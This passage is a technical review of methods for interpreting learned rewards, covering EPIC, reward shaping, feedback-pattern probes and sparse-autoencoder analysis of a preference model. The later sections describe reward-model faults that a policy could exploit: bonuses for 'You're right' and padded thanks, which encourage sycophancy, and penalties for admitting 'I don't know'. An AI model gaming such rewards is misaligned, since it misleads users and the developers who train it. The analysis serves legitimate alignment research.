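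Learned rewards were harder to interpret. Jenner and Gleave trained some reward models on computer-generated preferences and others on expert demonstrations using adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward model and a policy against each other. In the gridworlds, the models trained on preferences still looked very noisy after preprocessing, though the goal tended to stand out somewhat more. The AIRL models were even further from the true reward.

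In mountain car, a standard control task, preprocessing made the learned rewards noticeably simpler but left noise. To check whether the method caused the noise, Jenner and Gleave applied it to shaped versions of the true reward, and it recovered simple curves without noise. The remaining noise is therefore probably error in the learned rewards, so a noisy result can help a developer detect such errors. Jenner and Gleave judged readability from the plots and did not test whether users understood the simplified rewards better.

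Shaping preserves the best policy but can make it easier or harder for a training algorithm to find. Training on the original reward may therefore produce different behaviour from training on the equivalent, simplified version that is displayed.

### EPIC, a distance between reward functions

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, remove shaping with a formula instead of a search. Their measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), first converts each reward function to a standard form:

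canon(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, U, S′) − R(s, U, S′) − γR(S, U, S′)]

Here S and S′ are random states, U is a random action, and E is the average over them. The formula adds γ times the average reward for leaving s′, then subtracts both the average reward for leaving s and γ times the overall average reward. Raising the potential of s′ increases the reward for arriving there and lowers the average reward for leaving it, and the two effects cancel.

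Applying this to the chain requires a reward for every pair of states, including jumps that the chain does not allow. Suppose R gives 1 for any move that ends in C, and all three states are equally likely. Under R′, the average reward is then 1.83 for leaving A or C, −3.17 for leaving B, and 0.17 overall. The shaped reward for A to B becomes

4.5 + 0.9 × (−3.17) − 1.83 − 0.9 × 0.17 ≈ −0.33

and the shaped reward for B to C becomes 0.67. The original rewards of 0 and 1 also become −0.33 and 0.67, so the disguise is gone.

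EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, which removes differences of scale, and converts it to a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The EPIC distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. If rewards depend only on the state that the agent reaches, standardising them only subtracts a constant, so EPIC depends only on the correlation between the original rewards. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this shortcut to compare the true reward with rewards from CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

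Gleave and colleagues tested whether EPIC predicts the results of training in a maze where a point must get around a wall to a goal. They trained policies in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Returns closer to zero are better:

| Reward | Distance, random play | Distance, mixed play | Return, original maze | Return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
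| Fitted to true reward values | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The two AIRL rewards show why watching a policy can be misleading. The policies that AIRL trained alongside them did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but policies trained from scratch on the same rewards failed. Both rewards were far from the true one as measured by EPIC.

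Gleave and colleagues designed Mirage to defeat such measures. It matches the true reward except near a spot behind the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Random play rarely reaches that spot, so the distance computed from random play is tiny. The distance computed from an expert policy's transitions is even smaller, at 0.00005. Mixing random and expert play reveals the fault because the mixture often gets around the wall and then strays from the goal. Like accuracy on held-out pairs, EPIC can therefore miss a fault when the test data do not include the situations where it appears.

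A theorem by Gleave and colleagues limits how much true return a policy can lose if it is optimal for the wrong reward. The limit is proportional to the EPIC distance and to a factor K, which depends on how well the test transitions cover what the optimal policies do. With uniform coverage, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. For a 10 × 10 grid with five actions that is 50,000, so the guarantee can be very loose. Skalse and colleagues object that the theorem covers only optimal policies, and they prove that EPIC gives no upper or lower bound on worst-case loss as they define it. Their own measures give both bounds and track that loss more closely in experiments, but unlike EPIC, these measures require knowledge of how the environment responds to actions.

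More fundamentally, EPIC measures the distance between two reward functions, so it cannot show whether a single new reward model is correct. If two learned rewards are 0.4 apart, either or both could be wrong. A benchmark can supply the true reward as a reference, but developers learn rewards because they cannot write the true one down. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward models from different methods by distance and trusting the larger groups more. This would help if the models' errors were independent, but models trained on the same data could form a large group because they share a spurious feature.

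*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) replaces the reference reward with human judgements. Its Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how closely a reward function's ranking of stretches of behaviour matches a person's. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives a version for pairs that runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Without ties, it is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the total, which is pairwise accuracy on a different scale and has the same limits. For example, a reward function that matches the person on 8 pairs out of 10 gets 0.6.

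### Contrasting trajectories and readable trees

EPIC measures how far apart two rewards are but not what either of them rewards. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Jan Wehner, Frans Oliehoek and Luciano Cavalcante Siebert try to convey that with contrasting stretches of behaviour. Both stretches start from the same state, and six criteria determine which pair to show:

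- validity, the gap between the average rewards of the two stretches
- proximity, how similar the two stretches are
- diversity, how much the pair differs from earlier explanations
- state importance, which is meant to favour starting points where the policy strongly prefers some actions
- realism, which favours alternatives with high reward because a policy trained on the reward would be likely to produce them
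- sparsity, which favours short stretches

The method scales each criterion to between 0 and 1 and adds them with adjustable weights. One algorithm uses tree search to look for the highest total. It tries different next actions, including stopping, completes each candidate with random play, and uses their totals to choose the next action. A simpler algorithm departs from the original behaviour three times and then follows the policy, with a 55 per cent chance of stopping at each step. Both try every state of the original episode as a starting point.

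Wehner and colleagues tested the explanations on one reward model, learned with AIRL, in one gridworld, a burning building with seven people to rescue and a fire extinguisher. The observer was a neural network instead of a person. It received 46 handmade features of each stretch, such as the number of people rescued, and learned from 800 explanations to predict the average reward. On unseen explanations, its predictions correlated with the actual rewards at 0.60 at most. Explanations from the tree search worked best, and random ones did much worse. With a linear observer, the correlations were only about 0.1 to 0.4, and the simpler algorithm did better than the tree search. The ranking of the algorithms therefore depends on the observer, and nobody has established it for people.

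The tree search also produced stretches averaging only 2.8 steps, which is short for a method meant to reveal what a model rewards over several steps.

Shaping can also make the explanations misleading, because they show raw average rewards. Under R, a stretch of the chain that stops at B averages 0, and one that continues to C averages 0.5, which suggests that the reward encourages reaching C. Under R′, the averages are 4.5 and 0.25, and a user would conclude the opposite. Preprocessing the reward might help, as Jenner and Gleave recommend for other ways of displaying rewards, but Wehner and colleagues did not combine the two methods.

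An alternative is to learn a reward function that people can read from the start, such as a decision tree. A tree applies a series of simple tests to the situation, such as whether the agent is within two squares of the goal, and each path through the tests ends in a reward. Wehner and colleagues cite several projects that learn rewards this way and warn that these readable forms can reduce performance, though they do not measure by how much. Shaping can also make a readable reward function just as misleading as an opaque one, as in a tree that gives 4.5 for reaching B and −4 for reaching C.

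### What carries over to language models

For a language-model reward model, the prompt corresponds to the starting state, and the model scores the whole answer at once. A term f(x) that depends only on the prompt x, such as ten extra points for every answer to a cooking question, cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss because both answers being compared have the same prompt. It corresponds to the −Φ(s₀) that shaping adds to every return from the starting state s₀. Adding f(x) doesn't change which answer to each prompt is best, even if the training objective also penalises drift from the original language model.

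EPIC removes the effects of shaping before it compares rewards, and comparisons between two language-model reward models need a similar step. Suppose one model gives 11 and 9 to two answers about cooking, and −9 and −11 to two about tax law. The other gives the same answers 9 and 11, then −11 and −9. The correlation between their scores is 0.98, yet they disagree about which answer is better on both prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average score first changes the correlation to −1. Similarly, Gleave and colleagues prove that when starting states vary, shaping can make two rewards look almost identical or almost opposite when compared by their episode returns, whatever their real relation.

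Saliency maps and other tools that explain a raw score may likewise highlight the parts of the prompt that determine f(x), which is another reason to explain score differences instead. Parts of the prompt can still matter if they change how the model scores the answers relative to each other.

Scale invariance carries over less well. Doubling every score leaves the order of answers unchanged, but if two answers' original scores differ by 1.5, it raises the implied probability that the higher-scoring one is preferred from 0.82 to 0.95. In policy training, doubling the scores has the same effect as halving the penalty for drift.

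Searching for a simpler equivalent reward can achieve little here beyond removing f(x), which subtracting an average for each prompt already does. The remaining function of the answer may be as complicated as before. Decision trees are hard to use for a different reason. Their splits must test inputs with clear meanings, and the individual tokens of a text are poorly suited to that.

Contrasting examples transfer more directly. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) starts from a pair of answers and alters them along high-level attributes that people use to evaluate answers. Some alterations reverse the reward model's preference and others don't, which indicates what the preference depends on. Since all the answers belong to one prompt, f(x) cancels here too. The method is not guaranteed to find an alteration that reverses a given preference. It also groups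 together all alterations that leave the preference unreversed, whether they narrowed or widened the gap between the answers.

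## Probes for the feedback signal inside RLHF-trained language models

The studies discussed so far, including those by Michaud and colleagues and by Jenner and Gleave, examined rewards. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024), Marks, Abdullah and colleagues cite that work as background but examine the policy, a language model already trained on feedback. They ask whether the model learned the preferences behind the feedback or only something that scores well.

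### What a policy can show about its reward

Unlike a reward model, a policy does not output a score, and nothing inside it has to correspond to a reward. *Beyond Training Objectives* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, called the changes that training makes to a policy an "implicit reward model" to highlight that the policy may not compute a reward explicitly. The published version calls these changes learned feedback patterns, meaning differences in activations that result from feedback training and improve the outputs by the standard of that training.

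A policy gives only indirect evidence about a reward. Suppose a reward model gives two extra points to any answer that contains a recipe. If the policy never writes a recipe during training, it never receives the bonus, and no probe of the policy will find it. The policy also keeps what it learned from ordinary text before the feedback, so a probe might detect a representation of good and bad that has nothing to do with the reward. Examining the reward model directly avoids both problems, and *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* does this with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. However, finding out which parts of the reward the policy learned still requires examining the policy.

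Marks and colleagues did not use a learned reward model in their main experiments. One task used a fixed, fully known list of word values. The others used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO still implies a reward. Apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, this reward is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability after training and its probability before. Anyone with both versions of the model can compute this log ratio without a probe, but Marks and colleagues looked for the signal in the activations.

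### The first experiments on Pythia

The project began with a smaller experiment on Pythia, a family of open language models. In a LessWrong post, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues described training SAEs on the models before and after reinforcement learning. For each layer, they trained two SAEs of different sizes and kept the features that appeared in both, since those are more likely to be real. GPT-4 then wrote a description of each feature.

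To measure how well a model had learned its reward, Marks and colleagues took 150 feature descriptions, 30 for each of five layers, and looked up their words in the list of word values that served as the reward. They used the absolute values as a score. The tuned models scored higher than the originals at all three sizes, from 70 million to 410 million parameters. The researchers called this measure fairly primitive. It scores the words GPT-4 used in the descriptions, and it counts a feature in full even if the model hardly uses it.

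In a second test, the reward came from a neural network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Of 50 features in the tuned Pythia-70m, 21 had descriptions mentioning opinions or reviews of films, compared with 13 in the original model. With samples of 50, that gap could well be chance. The authors also doubted that the original model devoted 13 of 50 features to opinions about films, because all the texts they used were film reviews, so GPT-4 could not tell a feature for criticism in general from one for criticism of films. They concluded that they could not show from this data that the model had properly internalised its reward.

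### From a word list to an implied reward

For the published study, the reward came from VADER, a list of words that human annotators had rated from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive), with ten ratings averaged for each word. The reward for a text is

reward = (1/5) × (sum of the values of its words), limited to between −10 and 10

A text whose only listed words are "great" (3.1) and "bad" (−2.5) gets a reward of 0.12. Three small models, Pythia-70m, Pythia-160m and GPT-Neo-125m, learned with PPO to complete the openings of film reviews in ways that raised this reward. For the DPO tasks, Marks and colleagues added a larger model, Gemma-2b. One dataset favoured helpful and harmless answers, and the other toxic ones.

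They then compared each model's parameters before and after training and selected the five layers whose MLPs had changed most. (The MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token's vector separately.) They expected these layers to hold most of what the model had learned from the feedback. Pythia-70m has six layers, so this selection excludes only one.

As in the early experiments, they trained two SAEs per layer. For each token x in its context, they joined the outputs of the smaller SAEs from all five layers into one vector, A(x). To get a feedback signal from these vectors, they built triples of texts such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". For the sentiment task, they took film reviews that contained a VADER word and replaced that word with a positive, neutral or negative one. The earlier version of the study used 6,602 such triples.

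The implied feedback for the positive and negative words is a distance from the neutral one:

Δ₊ = ‖A(x₊) − A(x₀)‖ and Δ₋ = −‖A(x₋) − A(x₀)‖

If "great" is 3 units from "okay" and "awful" is 4 units from it, the labels are 3 and −4. Marks and colleagues rescaled the labels to the range of the reward and trained a linear regression probe to predict them from A(x). They compared the probe's predictions with VADER and treated the difference as a measure of how far the model had diverged from its feedback.

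However, a distance has no sign, so the minus sign in Δ₋ comes from the researchers, who already knew which word was negative. If the policy had learned to treat "awful" as praise, the label for "awful" would still be negative. Marks and colleagues acknowledge in the earlier version that the known reward may contaminate the labels in this way if a model has diverged badly. They say that choosing strongly positive and negative words mostly avoids the problem, but also skews the probe's training towards extreme cases. This is a serious weakness in a method for measuring divergence, because the labels are valid only if the model has the direction right.

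The distance is also hard to interpret because it includes everything that changes when one word replaces another. Marks and colleagues reply that in a large and varied dataset only the intended contrast will fit the labels. That argument works for incidental features of the surrounding sentence, which average out, but less well for properties of the word itself, since "marvelous" is rarer than "good" whatever the surrounding sentence.

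### How well the probes recovered the lexicon

Marks and colleagues compared the two sets of word values with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of words, 0 if they agree no more often than they disagree, and −1 if they disagree on every pair. They also counted how often the probe gave a word the right sign:

| Model | Kendall's tau | p-value | Positive words with right sign | Negative words with right sign |
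|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 0.014 | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 0.26 | 81.4% | 92.2% |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 0.48 | 76.4% | 84.2% |

The correlation for Pythia-160m is very low, although the paper describes it as high. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.093 means that the probe put about 55 per cent of word pairs in the right order, where guessing would get 50. The p-value suggests that the relation is probably not zero, and it would stay just under 0.05 after a correction for testing three models. The other two results are compatible with no relation.

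Marks and colleagues suggest that their training data were badly unbalanced, and that either the models never learned such fine distinctions or a linear probe on five layers may be unable to recover them. In Pythia-160m, the probe was more accurate for words that the tuned model generated often. This makes sense, because PPO gives the policy one number for a whole text, and the policy learns only from words it produces. Replacing "good" with "great" raises the reward by just 0.24. But words the model generates often are probably also common in film reviews, so the probe may have had more examples of them.

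The table's columns are hard to reconcile. Suppose half of the words are positive and half are negative. If the Pythia-160m probe gets the sign right as often as the table shows, it must correctly order at least 75 per cent of the pairs that contain one word of each kind. Even if it ordered all other pairs at random, tau would be about 0.25, not 0.093. The paper also lists GPT-Neo-125m's predicted values for a random sample of eleven words. Tau for those eleven is more than 0.5, against a reported 0.023 for the full set. Perhaps the calculations used different sets of words, or one kind of word heavily outnumbered the other. Until someone explains the discrepancy, neither set of figures reliably measures how much of the lexicon the probes recovered.

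One of those eleven words is "precious", which VADER rates at 2.7 and the GPT-Neo-125m probe scored at −0.81. Marks and colleagues use the same word in their introduction to illustrate what a divergence between a model and its feedback would look like. This score does not establish that the model learned to treat "precious" as negative. The probe also scored "reluctantly" at 1.7, when the true value is −0.4, and a probe whose ranking is statistically indistinguishable from chance will make many such mistakes whatever the model has learned. A more direct test would check whether training had made the model less likely to write "precious" in a review.

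### Near-perfect accuracy without a base-model control

On both DPO tasks, the probe only had to classify a text as positive or negative, and it was right at least 99.8 per cent of the time for all four models. Marks and colleagues say this suggests that probes can learn a model's feedback patterns from five MLP layers.

This result is much less impressive because of how the labels were made. Llama 3 8B, another language model, graded texts from the helpful-and-harmless dataset for toxicity, danger and bias, and Marks and colleagues used the grades to generate positive, neutral and negative rewrites. They averaged the activation distances over each text and used the sign of the average as the label. The sign depends only on which kind of rewrite the text is, so the probe was learning to separate one kind from the other. It could do this using any regular difference between them, such as tone,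 length or a few particular words.

Marks and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to these activations in GPT-Neo-125m. A single direction accounted for 97 per cent of the variation, and the two classes differed mainly along it. They took this as a sign that the data had enough structure for the probe to use. It also means the task was very easy, and the direction could represent almost anything that distinguishes the rewrites.

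For the models trained to be toxic, Marks and colleagues swapped the positive and negative labels. Swapping the labels does not change how well a linear classifier can separate the two classes, and the probe for Pythia-70m scored 99.92 per cent on the helpful task and 99.88 per cent on the toxic one. The probe's high accuracy therefore cannot show whether a model has learned to be helpful or toxic.

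The most useful control would be to run the same procedure on each model as it was before feedback training. Learned feedback patterns are changes that training causes, so a probe provides evidence of them only if it does better on the tuned model than on the original. The paper reports no such comparison. The row it labels as a baseline, with a tau of −0.037, is a linear regression with random weights, so it shows only that an untrained probe fails, as expected. The original models could well reach 99.8 per cent too, since ordinary text contains plenty of polite and abusive language.

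### Removing the features that GPT-4 picked

Marks and colleagues tried to validate the probes by a second route. GPT-4 described the features that the two SAEs shared most closely and judged whether each was relevant to the training task. For the sentiment models, they then set the relevant features to zero and measured the average reward of 1,000 completions. The rewards before training come from the earlier version of the study:

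| Model | Before training | After training | After ablation | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.26 | 2.07 | 1.96 | 6% |
| Pythia-160m | −0.27 | 1.95 | 1.69 | 12% |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.68 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 0% |

The ablation is the only intervention in the study, so it is the best evidence that any of the features affect what the models write. Its effects are small, though. Each model kept at least 88 per cent of what it gained from training, either because other components have the same effect or because GPT-4 failed to identify the important features. The paper gives no error bars and does not report ablating an equal number of random features, so the drop in Pythia-160m may partly reflect general damage to the model. Removing features for positive sentiment might also make the original model's reviews less positive.

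The ablation tests the features GPT-4 chose, but these are only loosely connected to the probes. When the probe predicted strongly positive feedback, the chosen features were active 13.9 to 19.7 per cent of the time, compared with 4.1 to 9.1 per cent for the average feature. Features that respond to all film reviews, whether positive or negative, could produce the same gap. To rule that out, Marks and colleagues would need to show that the chosen features are less active when the probe predicts negative feedback.

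Two of the authors checked the descriptions by each answering 40 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they matched a feature's most activating texts to GPT-4's description of it, with three wrong descriptions and "none of the above" as the other options. They chose the right description 67.5 and 70 per cent of the time. The descriptions therefore help predict when a feature is active, at least on film reviews, but a good description does not establish that the feature is important to how the model works.

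Marks and colleagues warn that SAEs can learn features that are absent from the activations, or combinations of several features, so the features in their analysis may not be ones the language model uses. They argue that this does not harm their main claims, because a probe could be trained on the raw activations instead. That argument may hold for the probe's accuracy, but a probe on raw activations would give GPT-4 no features to describe. Marks and colleagues also acknowledge that the method does not explain how the features interact or how they affect the expected feedback.

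## Sparse autoencoder features in an early open preference model

An SAE on a reward model is easier to check than one on a policy, because any guess about a feature implies a prediction about one number, the score. Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann took advantage of this in their 2024 blog post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*. Brinkmann trained SAEs on an open reward model, and Riggs searched for the features that raised or lowered its score most, then wrote test answers meant to exploit them. They hoped to verify that the model rewards what developers intend, such as helpfulness and honesty, and doesn't reward deception or sycophancy.

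### The reward model and its SAEs

The developers trained the reward model on Anthropic's HH (helpful and harmless) data, about 160,000 preference pairs from conversations with an AI assistant. The post is inconsistent about which language model they started from. It calls the model GPT-J and gives its size as 6.9 billion parameters, but the model card *GPT-J 6B* lists 6.05 billion. The larger figure fits *Pythia-6.9B*, a bigger relative of the Pythia models that Marks and colleagues studied.

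Riggs's uploads to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, don't settle which reward model the post used. His profile, under the name Logan Riggs Smith, lists older SAEs for a GPT-J reward model and a Pythia one. The older Pythia files, in *pythia-6.9-rm*, carry the name of an open reward model that the account usvsnsp shared. The files for the post itself, in *rm*, don't identify a model. Each is 1.07 gigabytes, the right size for an SAE with 32,768 features and activations of 4,096 entries, but both GPT-J and the Pythia model have activations of that length. In the comments under the post, Riggs said the model was GPT-J but described it as having 7 billion parameters.

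The uncertainty matters little for the findings, since both GPT-J, from 2021, and Pythia, from 2023, are weak by current standards. It does leave the relative depth of the SAEs unclear, because layer 20 is about 71 per cent of the way through GPT-J's 28 layers and about 63 per cent through Pythia's 32.

Brinkmann trained gated SAEs, a design from Google DeepMind, on the residual stream at layers 2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20, using 125 million tokens of web text and HH conversations. In a standard SAE, the sparsity penalty also shrinks the coefficients of features that should be active. A gated SAE calculates separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, and applies the penalty only to the first calculation, which avoids much of the shrinkage.

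The SAEs for the later layers were harder to interpret and reconstructed the activations less well. At layer 20, the reconstructions pointed in nearly the right direction but left much of the variance unexplained. This can happen if all activations share a large component. Suppose every activation is the same vector of length 100 plus a varying part of length 10 at right angles to it. An SAE that always returned the shared vector would have a cosine similarity of 0.995, where 1 means the same direction, but explain none of the variance.

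SAEs assume that a layer's activations are sparse sums of features. Riggs suspected that this may not hold in late layers, especially in a reward model. That would be a serious limitation of SAEs, because the late layers turn what the network has computed about an answer into a score.

### From 32,000 features to a few phrases

Riggs discarded unusually long conversations and scored both answers in each remaining pair. He kept the 2,000 pairs, out of about 155,000 (about 1.3 per cent), with the largest difference in score between the chosen and rejected answers. He warned that the search would miss many features that matter elsewhere. If he took the chosen score minus the rejected one, the selection also left out every pair on which the model strongly disagreed with the annotators, which a developer might most want to inspect. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026)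 used SAEs to describe the overall contents of preference datasets.

The next step was to rank the features. Ablating each of the 32,000 features in a layer would give an exact answer but would take tens of thousands of runs for every batch of texts. Attribution patching, the gradient-based form of attribution, gives an estimate for all of them at once. If z is a feature's activation at some token and r is the score, then

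change in score from ablating the feature ≈ −z × (average of ∂r/∂z at several points between z and 0)

Estimating a feature's effect from the gradient at its actual activation alone can be badly wrong if the effect levels off. Suppose a feature adds 0.05 to the score per unit of activation, up to 24 units, and its activation is 40. Removing it would lower the score by 1.2, but a small change at 40 makes no difference, so the gradient and the estimate are both zero. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points, and Riggs used four. With points at 10, 20, 30 and 40, the gradients are 0.05, 0.05, 0 and 0, which average 0.025, so the estimated drop is 40 × 0.025 = 1.0.

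Riggs then ablated the 300 features with the largest estimated effects, one at a time, to measure the real change in score. This took about a hundredth of the work of ablating every feature. This step filters out features whose effects were overestimated, but it misses any whose effects were underestimated enough to keep them out of the top 300.

For each feature that survived, he read the texts on which ablation had changed the score most and guessed what the feature responded to. He then wrote short answers with and without that property, scored them, and ablated the feature again to see whether the difference in score disappeared. These answers are counterfactual inputs, like the gridworld transitions Michaud and colleagues built, and they could show that his guess was wrong.

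The search can also start from a hunch. In that case, Riggs recommends writing examples and counterexamples, running attribution patching on all of them, and looking at the features that affect only the examples. The counterexamples help because some of the highest-ranked features are active on nearly all text and reveal nothing about the hunch.

### Answers that lost points

One feature in layer 12 was most active on "know" in the phrase "I don't know". In one preference pair, the chosen answer contained this phrase and scored 4.79. Ablating the feature raised the score to 6.02 and left the rejected answer's score unchanged, since the feature was not active there. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an extra 1.23 points multiplies the answer's odds of beating any given alternative by about 3.4.

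Riggs then wrote a test for which "I don't know" was the intended answer. The model gave that answer −7.19, lower than its scores for a statement that Paris is the capital of France and a "yo mama" joke. Ablating the feature raised the score of every answer on which it was active, but did not account for the whole difference. Punctuation accounted for some of the rest, since the model also scored answers higher when they included it.

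This result is worrying for honesty because training on such a reward would encourage a policy to say something irrelevant instead of admitting ignorance. But the feature may not always be a fault, since many questions in the data have answers and people have good reason to prefer an assistant that gives them.

Another feature lowered the score for repeated text. Ablating it alone did not make the test answers score equally, so Riggs searched again and found a second feature, active on punctuation that follows a repetition. With both ablated, three of the four reasonable answers in his test scored about the same. The fourth, the direct response the prompt had requested, still scored lower.

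The two features' directions had a cosine similarity of 0.14. Random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.016, so the overlap is very unlikely to be chance. The SAE had apparently split one property, repetition, into at least two features.

Riggs repeated this test with five questions and four paraphrases of each answer. Ablation had its largest effect on exact repeats, a small effect on paraphrases and none on answers without repetition. The last result is weak evidence, because ablating a feature that is inactive on a text cannot change that text's score. Ablating an unrelated feature that was equally active on the repeats would have been a better control. Even when he also ablated the next few features that affected the score, the repeats scored below the other answers.

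Answers also lost points for containing URLs, and feature splitting was more extreme for these. The SAE had separate features for "://" after "https", the slash after ".com" and other parts of an address, and many of these features pointed in similar directions. Answers with made-up URLs scored below the irrelevant fact about Paris. Ablating the five strongest URL features together did not close the gap.

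### Answers that gained points

One of the features that raised the score responded to "No problem!", but only after a "Thank you". When scoring answers to a question about the capital of France, the model ranked the correct answer above several that did not mention Paris. It scored the correct answer even higher with "Thank you. No problem!" attached, although the user had not thanked the assistant and the phrase added no information.

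Riggs found four features behind this effect. They responded to the thanks, the punctuation after it and the reply. He tested them on fourteen answers, seven for each of two ways of stating the fact, with the extra phrases before or after it. After he ablated all four, only two of the padded answers fell back to the plain answer's score. Another lost much, but not all, of its advantage.

The clearest effect came from phrases conceding that the user was right, such as "You're right" and "I stand corrected", which made answers score much higher. Three features responded to these phrases, and ablating them removed only part of the gain. The effect also appeared when Riggs asked who wrote *Huckleberry Finn*, which mammal is the largest and how many planets the solar system has.

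Rewarding such phrases gives a policy an incentive to be sycophantic, but the test does not measure how often the model prefers a false answer because the user believes it. That would require a test in which the user states something false and the model chooses between agreeing with the user and correcting them.

For fun, Riggs combined several rewarded phrases in one answer and called such answers jailbreaks. The word usually refers to prompts that get a language model to break its rules, but here it means an edit that raises the score without improving the answer.

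Features active on the names of films and famous people failed the test. They appeared to affect the score, but Riggs could not write answers that changed it as expected. He guessed that they belonged to a group of features for items in a list, but did not test this. He first reported the failure in the comments, then added it to the post's main findings after a reader said that negative results belonged in the post.

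The examples are also unrepresentative of what the reward model had learned, because Riggs chose features that seemed interesting enough to build answers around. He said many others looked consistent with helpfulness, including features for staying on topic and for correct grammar. The post therefore shows that this reward model had exploitable faults, but not what share of its score came from them.

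### Why a gap usually remained

In most of these tests, ablation moved the score in the predicted direction, but by less than the full expected amount. Riggs and Brinkmann list this among their main findings and say they spent a couple of hours trying to improve the result.

The difficulty arises partly because editing a text and ablating a feature are different operations. Cutting "Thank you. No problem!" from an answer also removes two punctuation marks, shortens the answer and shifts the position of every later word, and each of these changes can affect the score. Riggs pointed out that the right comparison is often unclear even for a single character. For example, a researcher could try to undo the effect of an exclamation mark by deleting it or by replacing it with a full stop. He suggested recording which score-relevant features are active before and after each edit, so that researchers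 would at least know what else had changed.

The problem could also lie in the SAEs. A feature split into many pieces is hard to remove completely, and six SAEs do not cover every layer. An SAE's reconstruction is also incomplete, and the missing part may influence the score. SAEs are trained only for accurate reconstruction and sparsity, not to capture what matters to the reward, and Riggs found that most features did not matter to it. He proposed adding a term to the training loss to penalise errors in the difference between two answers' scores.

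The experiments do not show whether the leftover gap came mainly from the edits or from the SAEs. The features might still explain the preference well if the edits were the main source, but if the SAEs were, a developer who removed every suspicious feature could leave much of the fault in place. The experiments therefore give stronger evidence that the features affect the score than that they explain it.

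Riggs also questioned the whole approach. A developer who wants a more honest language model could find an honesty feature in the reward model and then train a policy on that reward, but it might be simpler to find the feature in the language model itself and hold it at a high value. Anthropic had done something similar with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which made its model Claude bring up the bridge constantly. Riggs thought it would be good if this made reward models unnecessary, even though his work would then matter less.

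### Whether reading examples would work as well

A commenter asked whether the SAEs were needed. A developer could instead read the highest-scoring answers, notice that many are long or contain thanks, make an ordinary answer longer or more polite, and see whether its score rises. The developer could then correct the training data. According to the commenter, AI companies already do this and have found strong spurious features this way, such as length.

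Riggs conceded part of this. He had little confidence that his current method would find spurious features across a large dataset without guidance, since it had not found all the features that affected the reward. He thought SAEs would be more useful after someone had noticed an answer with an undeservedly high score. Comparing that answer's features with those of a normal answer could suggest reasons for the difference in score. The comparison could also reveal accidental changes, such as removing the final full stop while shortening an answer to test the effect of length.

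This is a reasonable case for using SAEs as an aid to reading, but the post doesn't compare reading with and without them. A fair comparison would give two groups the same 2,000 pairs and the same amount of time, provide SAEs to only one group, and count the score-raising edits each group found. Riggs himself suggested another baseline, training linear probes directly on high and low rewards to see whether they led to equally effective edits.

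*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) argues for SAEs on different grounds, pointing out that earlier studies of how human and language-model judges differ picked the factors to investigate by hand, whereas SAEs can extract them automatically. This is an advantage over a fixed list of factors, but less of one over an attentive reader, who can also notice things that nobody listed in advance.

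Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes a similar problem in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. His team spent most of 2024 on SAEs, and at first tried to improve measures such as how well an SAE reconstructs a model. He doubts he learned much in the first half of that year, before the team began asking whether the technique was useful. In another of his examples, simply subtracting the difference between a model's activations on two prompts worked. Riggs and Brinkmann went beyond reconstruction measures and tested their features on actual scores, but they did not compare them with a simpler method.

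Another commenter, who writes as nostalgebraist, provided a small piece of evidence by counting strings in the training part of the HH data. The counts cover pairs in which only one of the two answers contains the string:

| String | Only in the chosen answer | Only in the rejected answer | Share in the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "https://" | 199 | 940 | 83% |
| "I don't know" | 165 | 230 | 58% |

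A program that compared how often each short string appears in chosen and rejected answers would probably have flagged "https://" and so revealed the URL penalty without an SAE.

The counts give a developer much less reason to expect a large penalty for "I don't know" than for URLs. If a reward model could distinguish the answers in a pair only by which one contained the string, it would minimise its loss by scoring that answer lower by the logarithm of the ratio between the counts. This is ln(940/199), or about 1.55 points, for URLs, and ln(230/165), or about 0.33 points, for "I don't know". Ablating the "I don't know" feature changed one score by 1.23, almost four times as much. That pair was among those most affected by ablation, so the average effect is presumably smaller, and the phrase may deserve a larger penalty in some contexts than in others. Still, a developer has to examine the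 model or test its scores to find out what it learned from the data.

Neither string would affect accuracy much. The URL pairs make up about 0.7 per cent of the data, and the "I don't know" pairs about 0.25 per cent. Misjudging all 199 pairs with a URL in the chosen answer would lower a model's accuracy by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

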